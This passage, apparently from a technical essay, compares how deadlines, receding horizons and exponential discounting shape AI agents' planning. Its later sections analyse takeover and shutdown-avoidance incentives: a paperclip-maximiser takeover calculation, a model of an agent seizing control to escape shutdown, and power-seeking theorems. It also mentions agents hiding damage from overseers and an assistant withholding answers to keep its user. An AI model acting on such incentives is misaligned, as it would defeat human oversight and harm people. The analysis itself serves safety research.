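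With a deadline at step 10, the agent waits ten steps for 0.9. With a deadline at step 1,000, it waits 990 steps longer for an extra 0.099. As the deadline m grows, the best time to collect gets later without limit, so an agent with no deadline would wait for ever, like Hutter's worker. The deadline ensures that the agent eventually collects, but it also determines when, even though the task itself makes step 1,000 only slightly better than step 900.

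Hutter suggests giving later rewards less weight when people would rather not wait long for small improvements. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for the best time to stop, and moving the deadline from step 100 to step 1,000 doesn't change this. The combined weights, γ^t up to step m and zero afterwards, are still anchored, so the agent remains consistent.

In some tasks, however, adding a discount doesn't change which plan the agent prefers. Adalat and colleagues proved this for episodes that always last H steps and give a reward only at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Discounting multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, γ^H, so their ranking stays the same. If H = 100 and γ = 0.99, a plan that succeeds 80% of the time has a discounted value of about 0.29, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a value of about 0.22. Lowering γ further would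 shrink both values but would not make the agent choose more short-sightedly.

The result depends on the fixed length. If success ends the episode early, the discount favours quick success. For example, if one plan succeeds 90% of the time at step 100 and another succeeds 60% of the time at step 10, their values with γ = 0.99 are about 0.33 and 0.54, so the agent picks the less reliable plan. Adalat and colleagues also showed that if γ is at least (1−ξ)^(1/H), the discounted value of a plan differs from its probability of success by at most ξ. For H = 100 and a difference of at most 0.01, γ must be about 0.9999. Setting γ = 1 removes the difference, and the deadline keeps the total finite.

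### Taking risks as time runs out

The driver in the queue takes a bigger risk at the last step because too little time is left to benefit from caution. The effect can be stronger when the agent can go bankrupt. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents whose rewards are added to a budget. An agent must stop when its budget reaches zero, and it does not bear any loss beyond what it had.

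In one of their games, an agent starts with $1 and chooses in each round between a sure gain of $1 and a coin toss that wins or loses $10. The toss gains nothing on average, so an agent with plenty of money would always take the sure dollar. But an agent with only $1 who loses the toss loses just that dollar and the chance to play the remaining rounds.

With three rounds to play, tossing first is better. A win leaves the agent with $11 and two rounds, which are together worth $13.75 on average with the best play. Since it wins half the time, the toss is worth $6.875. Taking the sure dollar leaves it with $2 and two rounds, worth $6.50. With ten rounds, the toss is worth only $10 and the sure dollar $11, because bankruptcy would forfeit the nine remaining rounds.

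Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved a general version. If the budget is small enough and the deadline close enough, the agent chooses the action with the best expected gains and disregards how large the losses could be. With a small budget and a distant deadline, it tends to choose whatever is most likely to let it keep acting. With a large enough budget, it maximises average reward. The proofs assume a single resource, known probabilities and perfect planning, so they describe incentives that real agents may follow imperfectly.

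All of this is consistent with the agent's original plan. An agent that gambles in the last round planned from the start to gamble if it got there with little money. But that plan can be bad for the people it acts for, who may have to cover the losses or may care about a longer period than the agent does.

A larger penalty for bad outcomes does not solve this problem. In another of their examples, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied. A moderate answer raises satisfaction by 7 points on average. A very detailed one raises it by only 4.5 on average, because it has a 5% chance of lowering it by 100. But if the user has only 10 points of satisfaction left and one exchange remains, the assistant can lose at most 10. It then values the detailed answer at 9 and the moderate one at 8. Raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000 would leave both figures unchanged. The designer has to make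 a safe alternative more rewarding or give the agent a longer horizon.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested several language models on the coin game. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the toss when the game had three rounds and the sure dollar when it had ten. Two models without extended reasoning always took the sure dollar, and so did the reasoning models when told to answer quickly. The demonstration was small, and the prompt stated the number of rounds and asked for the highest expected return. It shows that the reasoning models could work out the best play under a deadline, which is different from having a deadline of their own.

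### Indifference after the deadline

Suppose the deadline is step 10. At that step the agent can take an action that brings a reward of 1 but destroys 100 units of reward at step 11. The agent values the action at 1 and doing nothing at 0, so it takes the action. It would do the same if the loss were a million. If the deadline were step 11, it would value the action with the loss of 100 at −99 and refuse.

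Pardo and colleagues built a small environment with this structure. The agent can stay in a safe state, where it receives no reward, or jump into an inescapable trap, which gives a reward of 1 at once and a penalty of 1 at every later step. If the episode lasts T steps, the best policy is to stay for T−1 steps and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty arrives. If the agent were left running for another hundred steps, it would lose 100.

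They saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward. When the robot knew the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance, which would have left it lying on the ground if the simulation had continued.

For tasks meant to go on indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues had the learning algorithm estimate what the agent could still have earned from its final position when an episode ran out of time, and add that to the agent's return. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, the robot could hop for at least a million steps. The change removes the deadline from the agent's objective, so a designer who wants to limit the agent's concern for the future cannot use it. It also shows that a time limit in training need not be a deadline in the sense of this scheme. Whether it is one depends largely on whether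 the algorithm treats the future after the cutoff as worth nothing or estimates its value.

The same indifference makes a deadline attractive for safety, since power gained after the deadline is useless to the agent. But the agent also has no reason to leave the world in good order, and even a tiny reward before the deadline outweighs any amount of damage afterwards. If a destructive action doesn't change the agent's reward before the deadline, the tie-breaking rule determines whether the agent takes it.

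A designer can deal with particular kinds of damage by penalizing the agent for them before the deadline. In the example, any penalty above 1 at step 10 prevents the action. But the overseers must foresee the damage by step 10, and the penalty gives the agent a reason to hide it from them until then. The penalty also does not deter an agent that, like the nearly bankrupt gambler, has too little left to lose.

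### Deadlines that reset

Many systems work in episodes, with a new deadline each time. Within an episode the agent gives every remaining reward a weight of 1, and it gives later episodes no weight at all. With episodes of three steps:

| | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k=1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k=2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k=3 | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
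| k=4 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lattimore and Hutter's examples do not include this scheme, but their condition for consistency can be applied to it. The condition requires the fourth row to be a multiple of the part of the first row above it. That part is all zeros and the fourth row contains a 1, so the condition fails. The scheme is therefore inconsistent across the boundary between episodes, although the selves within each episode agree.

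As with the agent that counts only the present step, the earlier self loses nothing from this inconsistency, because at step 1 it is indifferent between all plans for steps 4 to 6. It would not give up any reward, however small, to restrict the later self's choices. Two selves can both lose from a conflict only if they care about some of the same rewards and weight them differently, but the first episode's selves and the second episode's selves care about entirely separate rewards.

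The earlier self neglects the later one instead. Suppose every episode offers an action that gains 1 now and loses 100 in the next episode. Each self takes it. Over ten episodes the agent gains 10 and loses 900, whereas it could have had 0 by never taking the action. Every self after the first ends up with −99 and would have been better off if none had taken the action, but each can act only after the previous self has taken it.

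Because the earlier self is indifferent to later episodes, it would also let someone else bind its successor in exchange for a reward of 0.01 in the current episode, though it would not give up any reward to bind its successor itself.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested an extreme case in which the deadline resets at every step. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting raises the current reward but lowers the reward at the next step, and cooperating does the reverse. An agent that counts only the present step should always defect. They treated defection as the correct result because they were testing whether an agent meant to be short-sighted really was.

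Ordinary learning algorithms generally behaved as intended, though Q-learning, a common method, sometimes cooperated. Cooperation also appeared when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Cooperating can raise a learner's earnings after the point where its objective stops counting them. A learner that has cooperated can therefore be earning more when the learners are compared, so the copying can spread cooperation even though no learner's own objective rewards it.

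Krueger and colleagues countered this by rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own earlier cooperation. The rotation worked in their simple tests but not in a simulation of a system that recommends content to users. A designer who relies on the agent in each episode to ignore the next episode must therefore do more than reset the rewards. Any outer process that compares or selects agents must not reward effects that carry over between episodes. Whether training in episodes gives a language model goals that end with the episode is a separate question.

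### Knowing the lifetime in advance

The designer has to choose the deadline m before the agent starts. But Hutter points out that people seldom know an agent's lifetime in advance, because how long they are willing to run it often depends on how well it performs. Lattimore and Hutter raise the same objection and add that a fixed lifetime rules out studying how an agent behaves in the long run.

A wrong guess can cause problems whether it is too late or too early. If operators shut down the waiting agent with m = 100 at step 60, while it is still waiting, it gets nothing, although it could have had about 0.98. If they keep it running after step 100, it no longer has any preferences. If at step 90 they extend the deadline to step 200, the weights for the extra steps jump from 0 to 1, and the agent now plans to wait until step 200 instead of step 100. If they always extend the deadline shortly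 before it arrives, the agent will wait for ever.

If the operators know the odds of different lifetimes, they can use those instead of a single date. Suppose the agent has an even chance of shutting down after step 100 or after step 200. At the start, it gives a weight of 1 to each reward up to step 100 and 1/2 to each reward from step 101 to step 200. If it is still running at step 101, the weights on all the remaining steps double. Its choices stay the same because the relative weights haven't changed, so the agent stays consistent. The waiting agent would now stop waiting at step 100 and take a reward of 0.99, because waiting until step 200 is worth only half of 0.995.

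The method works only if the odds do not depend on what the agent does, and Hutter objects that they often do. If good results lead to an agent being run for longer, its actions affect how much of the future it will be there for, and it has a reason to please whoever decides how long it runs. In an example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an AI assistant loses its user if the user's satisfaction runs out. When satisfaction is low and a long conversation lies ahead, the assistant's best policy is to start with vague requests for more detail, which never annoy the user, and to hold back useful answers until it can risk getting one wrong.

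## Receding horizons: plans that are postponed for ever

With a receding horizon, a designer does not have to guess how long the agent will live. But the agent may keep changing its plans, and Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which it ends up with nothing as a result.

### An agent that never stops

The example is Hutter's waiting task, shifted by one step. The single reward for stopping at step t is t/(t+1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3.

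Suppose H = 2, so that the agent counts only the present step and the next one.

| Step | Reward for stopping now | Reward for stopping at the next step | The agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | wait, then stop at step 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | wait, then stop at step 3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | wait, then stop at step 4 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 101/102 | wait, then stop at step 101 |

At every step the agent intends to stop at the next one, so it never stops and earns nothing. This agent is naive; one that foresaw its later selves' choices would stop at step 1 or step 2.

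A longer window does not help. With H = 1,000, the agent plans at step 1 to stop at step 1,000, and at step 2 to stop at step 1,001. A completely short-sighted agent, with a window of one step, does better here than an agent with any longer window, because it sees nothing better than the 1/2 in front of it and takes it. An agent with a fixed deadline later than step 1 does better still, because it stops at the deadline.

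### When the exponential agent stops

An exponential agent at step t compares t/(t+1) now with γ(t+1)/(t+2) for stopping one step later. Waiting is better only if

γ > t(t+2)/(t+1)², or equivalently (t+1)² < 1/(1−γ).

The left side of the second inequality grows with t while the right side stays fixed, so the agent eventually stops. With γ = 0.9, the right side is 10. The agent waits at step 1, where the left side is 4, and at step 2, where it is 9. At step 3 the left side is 16, so the agent stops and collects 3/4. This was also its plan at step 1, when stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 was worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583. A more patient agent with γ = 0.999 stops at step 31.

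Now suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 can look only two steps ahead, so its weights are 1, 0.9 and then zero. It still stops at step 3, because the comparison above involves only the present step and the next. Its window is as short as that of the agent that never stops, but it discounts the reward by a tenth for each step of delay, and by step 3 the reward is no longer growing fast enough to make up for that.

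### Searching to a fixed depth

Many programs that look a fixed number of steps ahead still work well. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed that a program search a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions it reaches with a formula. The formula counts the pieces on each side, makes smaller adjustments for features such as mobility, and values the king so highly that no other advantage can outweigh its loss.

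The score stands in for the rest of the game. If it were a perfect guide to who would win, a program could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Real scores are rough, and a program can go wrong when something important happens just beyond its search depth. For example, it may give up a pawn to delay the loss of its queen by two moves. If the delay puts the loss beyond that depth, the program counts the queen as saved and ends up losing both. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in 1973. Programmers reduce it by making the program search further in unstable positions, such as the middle of an exchange of pieces.

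Chess programs can also postpone a win. If a program gives every forced checkmate the same score, it doesn't favour mate in two moves over mate in four, and it may put off the mate again and again. Programmers usually prevent this by scoring quicker mates slightly higher, which works like a mild discount. Lattimore and Hutter think seriously inconsistent behaviour is rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few strategic games have rewards that keep improving with delay.

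### Model predictive control

Engineers control chemical plants and many other systems with receding horizons, a method called model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model of the system to find the sequence of N control inputs that minimizes a cost function. It applies only the first input, measures the new state, and plans N steps ahead again. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) dates the idea to 1963 but says computers were too slow for it until the 1970s, when engineers applied it to chemical processes, which change slowly. It has since become one of the most popular modern control methods in industry.

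Replanning at every step lets the controller correct for disturbances, but it also creates the opportunity to postpone. Grüne sets out conditions under which the controller is nevertheless sure to bring the system to a chosen target state. The main ones are:

- Each step's cost is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it.
- Every plan must end inside a region around the target in which the controller is able to keep the system. This is the terminal constraint.
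- The controller adds a terminal cost F to each plan, depending on the state in which the plan ends. From any state in the region, some input must keep the system in the region and satisfy F(next state) ≤ F(state) − cost of the step.

The third condition makes F at least as large as the cost of continuing from the end of the window to the target, so the controller cannot lower the total cost by postponing work until after the window. In the simplest version, every plan must end exactly at the target, and F is zero.

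To see why these conditions work, suppose the controller has just carried out the first step of its best plan. It could now follow the rest of that plan and add one more step inside the region. By the third condition, the extra step does not raise the total cost. The best new plan therefore has a lower cost than the old one, by at least the cost of the step just taken. Away from the target every step has a cost, so the planned cost keeps falling, and since it cannot fall below zero, the system must approach the target.

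Lattimore and Hutter's environment lacks the first ingredient, because waiting there carries no penalty. If each wait carried a penalty of 0.01, the agent with the two-step window would stop at step 9 and collect 0.9, since waiting for step 10 would increase the reward by only about 0.009.

A controller can also do without a terminal cost and constraint if its window is long enough. Suppose that from every state, and for every plan length, the lowest possible cost is at most B times the lowest cost of a single step. With B = 2, Grüne's formula guarantees that a window of three steps is enough to reach the target at no more than 1.5 times the lowest possible total cost, and with five steps the factor is about 1.07. With B = 5, the formula gives no guarantee for windows shorter than nine steps.

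### Long windows that still fail

These guarantees apply to controllers with a known target. In economic model predictive control, the controller minimises a quantity that accumulates over time, such as energy use, and the best behaviour may be a repeating cycle. Müller and Grüne found in *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints* that such a controller can wait for ever, however long its window.

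In one version of their example, a system starts in a waiting state, where each step costs 1. Leaving this state also costs 1 and leads into a cycle whose two steps cost 0 and 1.5 in turn. The cycle costs 0.75 per step on average, so the controller should enter it at once. But the controller compares only the costs within its window:

| Window | Cost of leaving now | Cost of waiting one step, then leaving |
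|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1 | 2 |
| 3 steps | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 steps | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 steps | 4 | 3.5 |

With an odd window, waiting one step makes the plan end just after the free step, before the one that costs 1.5. This lowers the plan's cost by 0.5, whether the window is 3 steps or 3,001. At the next step the controller faces the same choice and waits again. Lattimore and Hutter's agent can never lose more than one unit of reward by waiting, but this controller's excess cost averages 0.25 per step for as long as it runs.

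The problem can occur even when both steps of the cycle have the same cost, as in Müller and Grüne's second example. There, the system can also leave the cycle by a step with very low cost followed by one with very high cost. Ending the plan on the low-cost step reduces the plan's total cost, because the high-cost step then falls outside the window. To get the timing right, the controller waits one step first, and it fails for every even window.

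One remedy is to make the controller carry out more of each plan. Müller and Grüne proved that, under suitable conditions, the long-run average cost comes close to the best possible if the controller follows each plan for a full cycle before making a new one. Equivalently, it can replan at every step but keep the end of the window fixed until a cycle has passed, which in effect gives it a temporary deadline. The same remedy works in Lattimore and Hutter's environment, where an agent that carries out both steps of its first plan stops at step 2 and collects 2/3.

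Another remedy is to require each plan to end on the best cycle, but then the designer must know the cycle in advance and redo the work whenever costs change. Letting the controller choose the cycle can bring the failure back. In an example from *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020), the controller identifies the best cycle but never moves towards it. For terminal costs, *On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions* (2026) adds an extra requirement when a cycle passes through the same state more than once.

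A third remedy changes the weights inside the window. In *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022) let the weights fall in a straight line, from 1 at the present step to 1/N at the last of N steps. With a window of three steps, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Leaving now costs 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, while waiting costs 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 1.67, so the controller leaves. Because the last steps count for little, the controller gains little by ending the plan at a convenient moment. Under standard assumptions, the average cost approaches the best possible as the window grows, and the designer doesn't need to know the cycle.

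By Strotz's result these weights are inconsistent, since they slide and are not exponential. Exponential weights would be consistent without the cutoff, but they would not suit this purpose because their total stays below a fixed limit however long the window is. A large one-off cost of reaching the cycle could then outweigh all the controller's later savings. But linear weights sometimes need a very long window. *On discount functions for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions* (Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to a large class of other weights, some of which performed much better in numerical examples, even with short windows.

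### What a cutoff costs

An agent with a consistent scheme may still have to cut off its calculations after N steps, because looking further would take too long. Lattimore and Hutter show that this does little harm if the weights have a finite sum and N is large enough. Let w(n) be the weight that the first self gives to a reward n steps away. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

regret ≤ w(N) + w(N+1) + … + w(2N−2).

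The limits of the sum depend on how far ahead the agent can see. During its first N steps, the agent may pass up rewards that its first self planned to collect, but only for something at least as valuable that has since come into view. At the Nth step it can see the next N−1 steps, which are N to 2N−2 steps from the start. The first self's loss therefore cannot exceed the total weight of those steps.

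With γ = 0.9 and N = 20, the sum is

0.9²⁰ + 0.9²¹ + … + 0.9³⁸ ≈ 1.05.

The agent could earn at most about 8.8 in its first window, so it loses at most 12% of that. Doubling the window to 40 steps lowers the bound to about 0.15. But how long a window must be to count as long depends on γ. With γ = 0.99 and N = 20, the bound is about 14.2 out of a possible 18.2, which guarantees very little.

Regret in this formula covers only rewards inside the first self's window, but the agent may also miss something valuable beyond it. Even if all rewards count, with their full exponential weights, the loss is at most the total weight beyond that window. For γ = 0.9 and N = 20, that is 0.9²⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 1.22 out of a possible 10.

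This follows from the sum of what the agent has earned so far and what it expects to earn within its current window, both weighted with the first self's weights. The sum never falls on average, because each move of the window adds a step and rewards are never negative. As the window moves, the weights on the steps in it shrink towards zero, and so does the expected part of the sum. In the long run, then, the agent must earn on average at least as much as it expected at the start.

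If every step in the window has a weight of 1, the expected part need not shrink. At every step, Lattimore and Hutter's waiting agent has earned nothing and expects to earn slightly more than it expected before. The formula doesn't protect against this either, because with equal weights the sum is N−1, while the agent could earn at most N in its first window. Lengthening the window only makes the bound larger.

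A similar distinction appears in finance, where banks measure market risk over the next ten days and credit and operational risk over the next year under the Basel II rules (Cohen and Elliott, 2018, *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*). These windows move forward each day, which can make decisions inconsistent even if the underlying measure of risk is consistent. Cohen and Elliott call a plan dependable if later changes never make it worse by the valuation of the self that made it. They proved that investment decisions with a moving horizon can be dependable under certain assumptions about the available policies. The exponential agent with a cutoff also makes dependable plans, if we count only the rewards inside each plan's window. The waiting agent does not, because its first self expected 2/3 and got nothing.

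### Approximating concern or defining it

A chess program searches only a few moves ahead because it cannot search to the end of the game, but its goal is still to win. Its short window approximates a concern for the whole game. If it plays badly, the programmer can deepen the search or improve how the program scores the last position it reaches, and either change brings it closer to that goal.

If an agent's window defines what it cares about, the window is not an approximation of some longer-term concern. The first self in Lattimore and Hutter's environment really does give no weight to step 3. If a designer chose the window to keep the agent short-sighted, lengthening it would defeat that purpose, and in that environment the agent would keep postponing its plan even with a longer window.

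A terminal value can also defeat the purpose of a limited horizon. Suppose a designer limits an agent's planning to ten steps but adds a score for the resources it controls at the end, as an estimate of what it could achieve with them later. The agent now has a reason to acquire resources that will be useful only after step 10. How far ahead an agent cares therefore depends on what the final score measures as well as on the length of the search.

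Two of the engineers' remedies keep the sharp limit. The first uses linear weights. With weights over 20 steps, the agent stops at step 4 for a reward of 4/5, but it still ignores everything beyond its window, and linear weights do not make it consistent in general. The second keeps the end of the window fixed until the agent reaches it, which makes the agent consistent within each window. With H = 20, it stops at step 20 for a reward of 20/21. But this scheme is a series of deadlines, and the agent still ignores damage that comes after the current one.

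## Exponential discounting: consistent plans and a bound that large stakes can break

An agent with exponential weights needs no deadline or window. Its weights have a finite sum, 1/(1−γ), so a best plan exists even if the agent runs for ever, as long as the rewards stay within fixed limits. Strotz proved that exponential weights are the only sliding weights that keep plans consistent. But they never reach zero, so a large enough reward can influence the agent however late it comes.

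### A constant chance of survival

An agent that survives each step with probability γ has a γ^n chance of still running n steps from now. If it counts every reward equally while it is running, its expected total reward equals the exponentially weighted sum. With γ = 0.99, it will run for 100 steps on average, including the present one.

This also explains why the agent keeps to its plans. An agent that has reached step 50 has the same chance of surviving the next ten steps as it had at step 1, so its age gives it no reason to plan differently. (If it did not know its chance of survival, it would learn something from having survived, and its weights would no longer be exponential.)

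The agent also does not need to know the time. With a fixed deadline, the driver stuck one place from the exit should stay in the queue with two steps left and overtake with one step left. With exponential weights and no deadline, the best action in that position is the same at every step. For γ = 0.95, always staying is worth 0.95 and always overtaking 0.88, so the driver stays. For γ = 0.5, the values are 0.67 and 0.84, so the driver overtakes at once.

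### How far ahead the agent looks

With exponential weights, the effective horizon, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), is also the delay that halves a reward's weight, so it can be called the agent's half-life. The agent should wait up to one more half-life for a reward twice as large, and up to log₂ M more half-lives for a reward M times as large.

| γ | Half-life (steps) | Break-even delay for a reward 1,000 times as large | Break-even delay for a reward 2¹⁰⁰ times as large |
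|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 135 | 1,350 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 6,900 | 69,300 |

Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is fair when rewards are of similar size, but the same agent will wait up to about 135 steps for a reward 1,000 times as large as an immediate one.

When the stakes are ordinary, the bound can keep an agent from finding the better option. Hutter points out that for any γ below 1, an agent choosing between slot machines can settle on the worse one for good. Suppose one machine always pays 0.5, and another has a 10% chance of being a machine that always pays 1 and otherwise pays nothing. If the second machine pays nothing, an agent that tries it loses 0.5 once and can then return to the first. If it pays 1, the agent gains an extra 0.5 at every step. Trying it is worthwhile only if γ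 is above about 0.89, so an agent with γ = 0.85 never does, even if it is the better machine. An agent with a higher γ also never tries it if the chance that it pays 1 is small enough.

### A hundred half-lives

One safety proposal is to give a prototype AI a half-life much shorter than a person's, so that developers can test it without risking a takeover. The usual thought experiment is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so an AI that seized the planet could make about 6 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips. If we allow another factor of a hundred for the advantage of working undisturbed, the total is roughly 10³⁰, or about 2¹⁰⁰. The AI would therefore reject any takeover that took more than 100 half-lives, which is 100 seconds if its half-life is one second.

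The arithmetic is correct if the alternative is to make one paperclip now. The factor of a hundred is generous, since an agent with a half-life of one second places little value on a long undisturbed future. Without that factor, the limit is 92 half-lives. Errors in the payoff barely change the limit, which depends on the payoff's logarithm. If the AI could use all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, about 10⁵⁶ grams, the limit would rise only to 186 half-lives.

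The half-life matters much more. An AI that manages projects might need a half-life of a week, and it would then consider takeovers lasting up to 100 weeks, or nearly two years. An AI that discounted at 5% a year, as a fairly patient person might, would have a half-life of 13.5 years and would consider takeovers lasting up to 1,350 years. The estimate offers real protection only if developers accept a very short-sighted system.

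### Free plans, growth and long shots

The estimate also assumes that the AI must give something up to pursue a takeover. If it can start a plan without giving anything up, it has a reason to do so however late the payoff comes. A payoff of 2¹⁰⁰ paperclips in 200 half-lives is still worth 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of a paperclip now. An agent with a deadline or a receding horizon would be indifferent to such a payoff if it came after the cutoff. In practice, rounding might hide such a small difference, since standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 + 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from 1, but relying on this would make the system's safety depend on its number format.

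A long takeover can also bring rewards along the way, like the long hacks described in *MONA*. If more machinery means more paperclips within minutes, even an AI that cares only about the next few minutes will keep acquiring machinery.

Growth can make even a heavily discounted reward worth waiting for. Suppose an agent's resources grow by a factor g at each step until it converts them into reward. Waiting n steps then multiplies their weighted value by (γg)^n. If g is greater than 1/γ, which means the resources double in less time than the agent's half-life, waiting another step always increases this value, so the agent keeps investing. If growth never slows, the weighted value rises without limit and no best plan exists. The agent then invests forever and never collects any reward, like Hutter's undiscounted worker.

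At 2% growth per step, resources double every 35 steps. An agent with γ = 0.95, whose half-life is 13.5 steps, spends everything immediately, while one with γ = 0.99, whose half-life is 69 steps, keeps investing. Growth in the real world eventually stops, but that may take a long time. If it stopped only after resources had grown 10³⁰-fold, the second agent would wait about 3,490 steps, or 51 half-lives, before collecting anything.

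If the chance of success is one in a million, the limit falls by only 20 half-lives, so the AI would still gamble on 10³⁰ paperclips up to 80 half-lives away. The AI might also give a tiny probability to a theory on which it could create a new universe full of paperclips, or send paperclips back in time to the present. If the imagined payoff is large enough, it outweighs both the low probability and the delay.

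Capping the reward for each step would help with both growth and long shots. If an agent earns a reward of 1 per step and can never earn more than 10, it will give up that reward for at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, half-lives. The cap would not prevent plans that require the agent to give up no reward, and without discounting it would not limit the agent's patience.

### Taking over to avoid shutdown

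An agent might also seize control simply to keep what it already has. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns r at every step while people have a probability p of shutting it down at each step. The agent can instead spend one step taking control. It then loses that step's reward and pays a cost C, but faces no further risk of shutdown. Its two options are worth

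cooperating: r/(1 − γ(1−p))

taking over: γr/(1−γ) − C.

If the agent cooperates, the risk of shutdown acts as extra discounting, with a combined factor of γ(1−p). For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this factor is 0.9801, which halves the half-life from 69 steps to about 34. With r = 1, the model gives these values:

| γ | p | Cooperating | Taking over, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
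| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9.17 | 9 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |

With a 1% risk of shutdown, the agent with γ = 0.9 would refuse a takeover even if C were zero, but the agent with γ = 0.99 would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to take over. If C is zero, an agent refuses when γ is below 1/(1+√p). For p = 0.01, that threshold is about 0.91, which corresponds to a half-life of roughly seven steps.

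The refusal at γ = 0.9 depends on the agent losing a step of earnings during the takeover. If it could keep earning, taking over would be worth 10 − C, and the agent would do it for any cost below 0.83. Without the lost step, every agent with γ above zero would accept a free takeover.

The model also makes the takeover quick and certain to succeed. If the takeover instead lasted n steps without reward, it would be worth γ^n·r/(1−γ) − C. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and no other cost, the agent would then accept a takeover of at most 68 steps, even if it faced no risk of shutdown during them. That is about one half-life, because removing the risk only doubles the value of the agent's future. The same agent would wait a hundred half-lives for a payoff of 2¹⁰⁰. A short half-life is therefore a much better safeguard against an agent that wants to protect a modest income than against one that could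 gain a planet.

Closer supervision can make the agent more willing to take over. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the agent would refuse to take over even if C were zero, but raising p to 0.1 makes it willing to do so for any C up to 3.74. Saklakov argues that if people know the agent would gain by taking over, they will try to shut it down first, so peaceful coexistence is unstable. In the model, the agent's incentive to take over disappears if C is large enough, for instance because the agent itself strongly objects to harming people.

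A designer also needs to know why an agent discounts. One agent might weight a reward n steps away by 0.98^n because it prefers early rewards, and another because it has a 2% chance of being shut down at each step. The two make the same choices as long as their actions cannot affect that chance. But if the second agent can prevent its shutdown, it becomes completely patient and would give up any finite amount of reward to secure an endless stream of rewards. The threat of shutdown is therefore a poor substitute for a preference for early rewards.

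### What the power-seeking theorems assume

In Saklakov's model, the agent has a particular reward. Other researchers have tried to show that an agent will avoid shutdown and seek power under most possible goals, and their results depend on γ in different ways.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep an environment fixed and consider every way of rearranging the rewards among its states. They say an action tends to be best if it is best under at least as many rearrangements as the alternative. Some of their theorems hold for every γ, but require one choice to lead to a copy of everything another choice offers. Their main result about shutdown requires less symmetry, but they proved it only for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward.

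The value of γ can change how often an agent chooses to shut down. Suppose it can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any of them forever. Each state, including shutdown, has a random reward from the same distribution. With γ = 0, the agent compares only shutdown and the corridor, so it chooses shutdown half the time. As γ approaches 1, only the final state matters, and shutdown is the best of the ten final states one time in ten.

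Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but have not proved it. Even at γ = 1, the action that brings more power need not be best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with random rewards in which that action is best only a third of the time, because seeking power would be a detour.

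Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training. They assume it has learned a goal at random from all those that fit its training. Their proof takes a goal that makes shutdown the best choice and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent can collect a reward only once at shutdown but many times at the other state, so after the swap it prefers to keep running.

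The swap works if the expected number of visits, discounted by γ, is greater than 1. If n states meet this condition, at least n/(n+1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. As γ rises, more states meet the condition, so a larger share of goals favours avoiding shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar list a high γ among their simplifying assumptions, but γ need not be very high. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state where it can stay, any γ above about 0.82 (a half-life of less than four steps) is enough. If it needs a hundred steps, the threshold is about 0.97 (a half-life of 20 steps). These low thresholds depend on the assumption that shutdown gives a reward only once.

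In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) makes no assumption about which goals are likely. He proves that even a minimally patient agent, one that would accept less now for more later in at least one case, will sometimes sacrifice something now to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button later. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. For example, an agent that would earn 4 at the next step by staying on would give up to 3.6 now to prevent a shutdown if γ = 0.9, but only 0.4 if γ = 0.1. Thornley adds that patience also makes agents useful, so a designer cannot remove this incentive without making the agent less useful.

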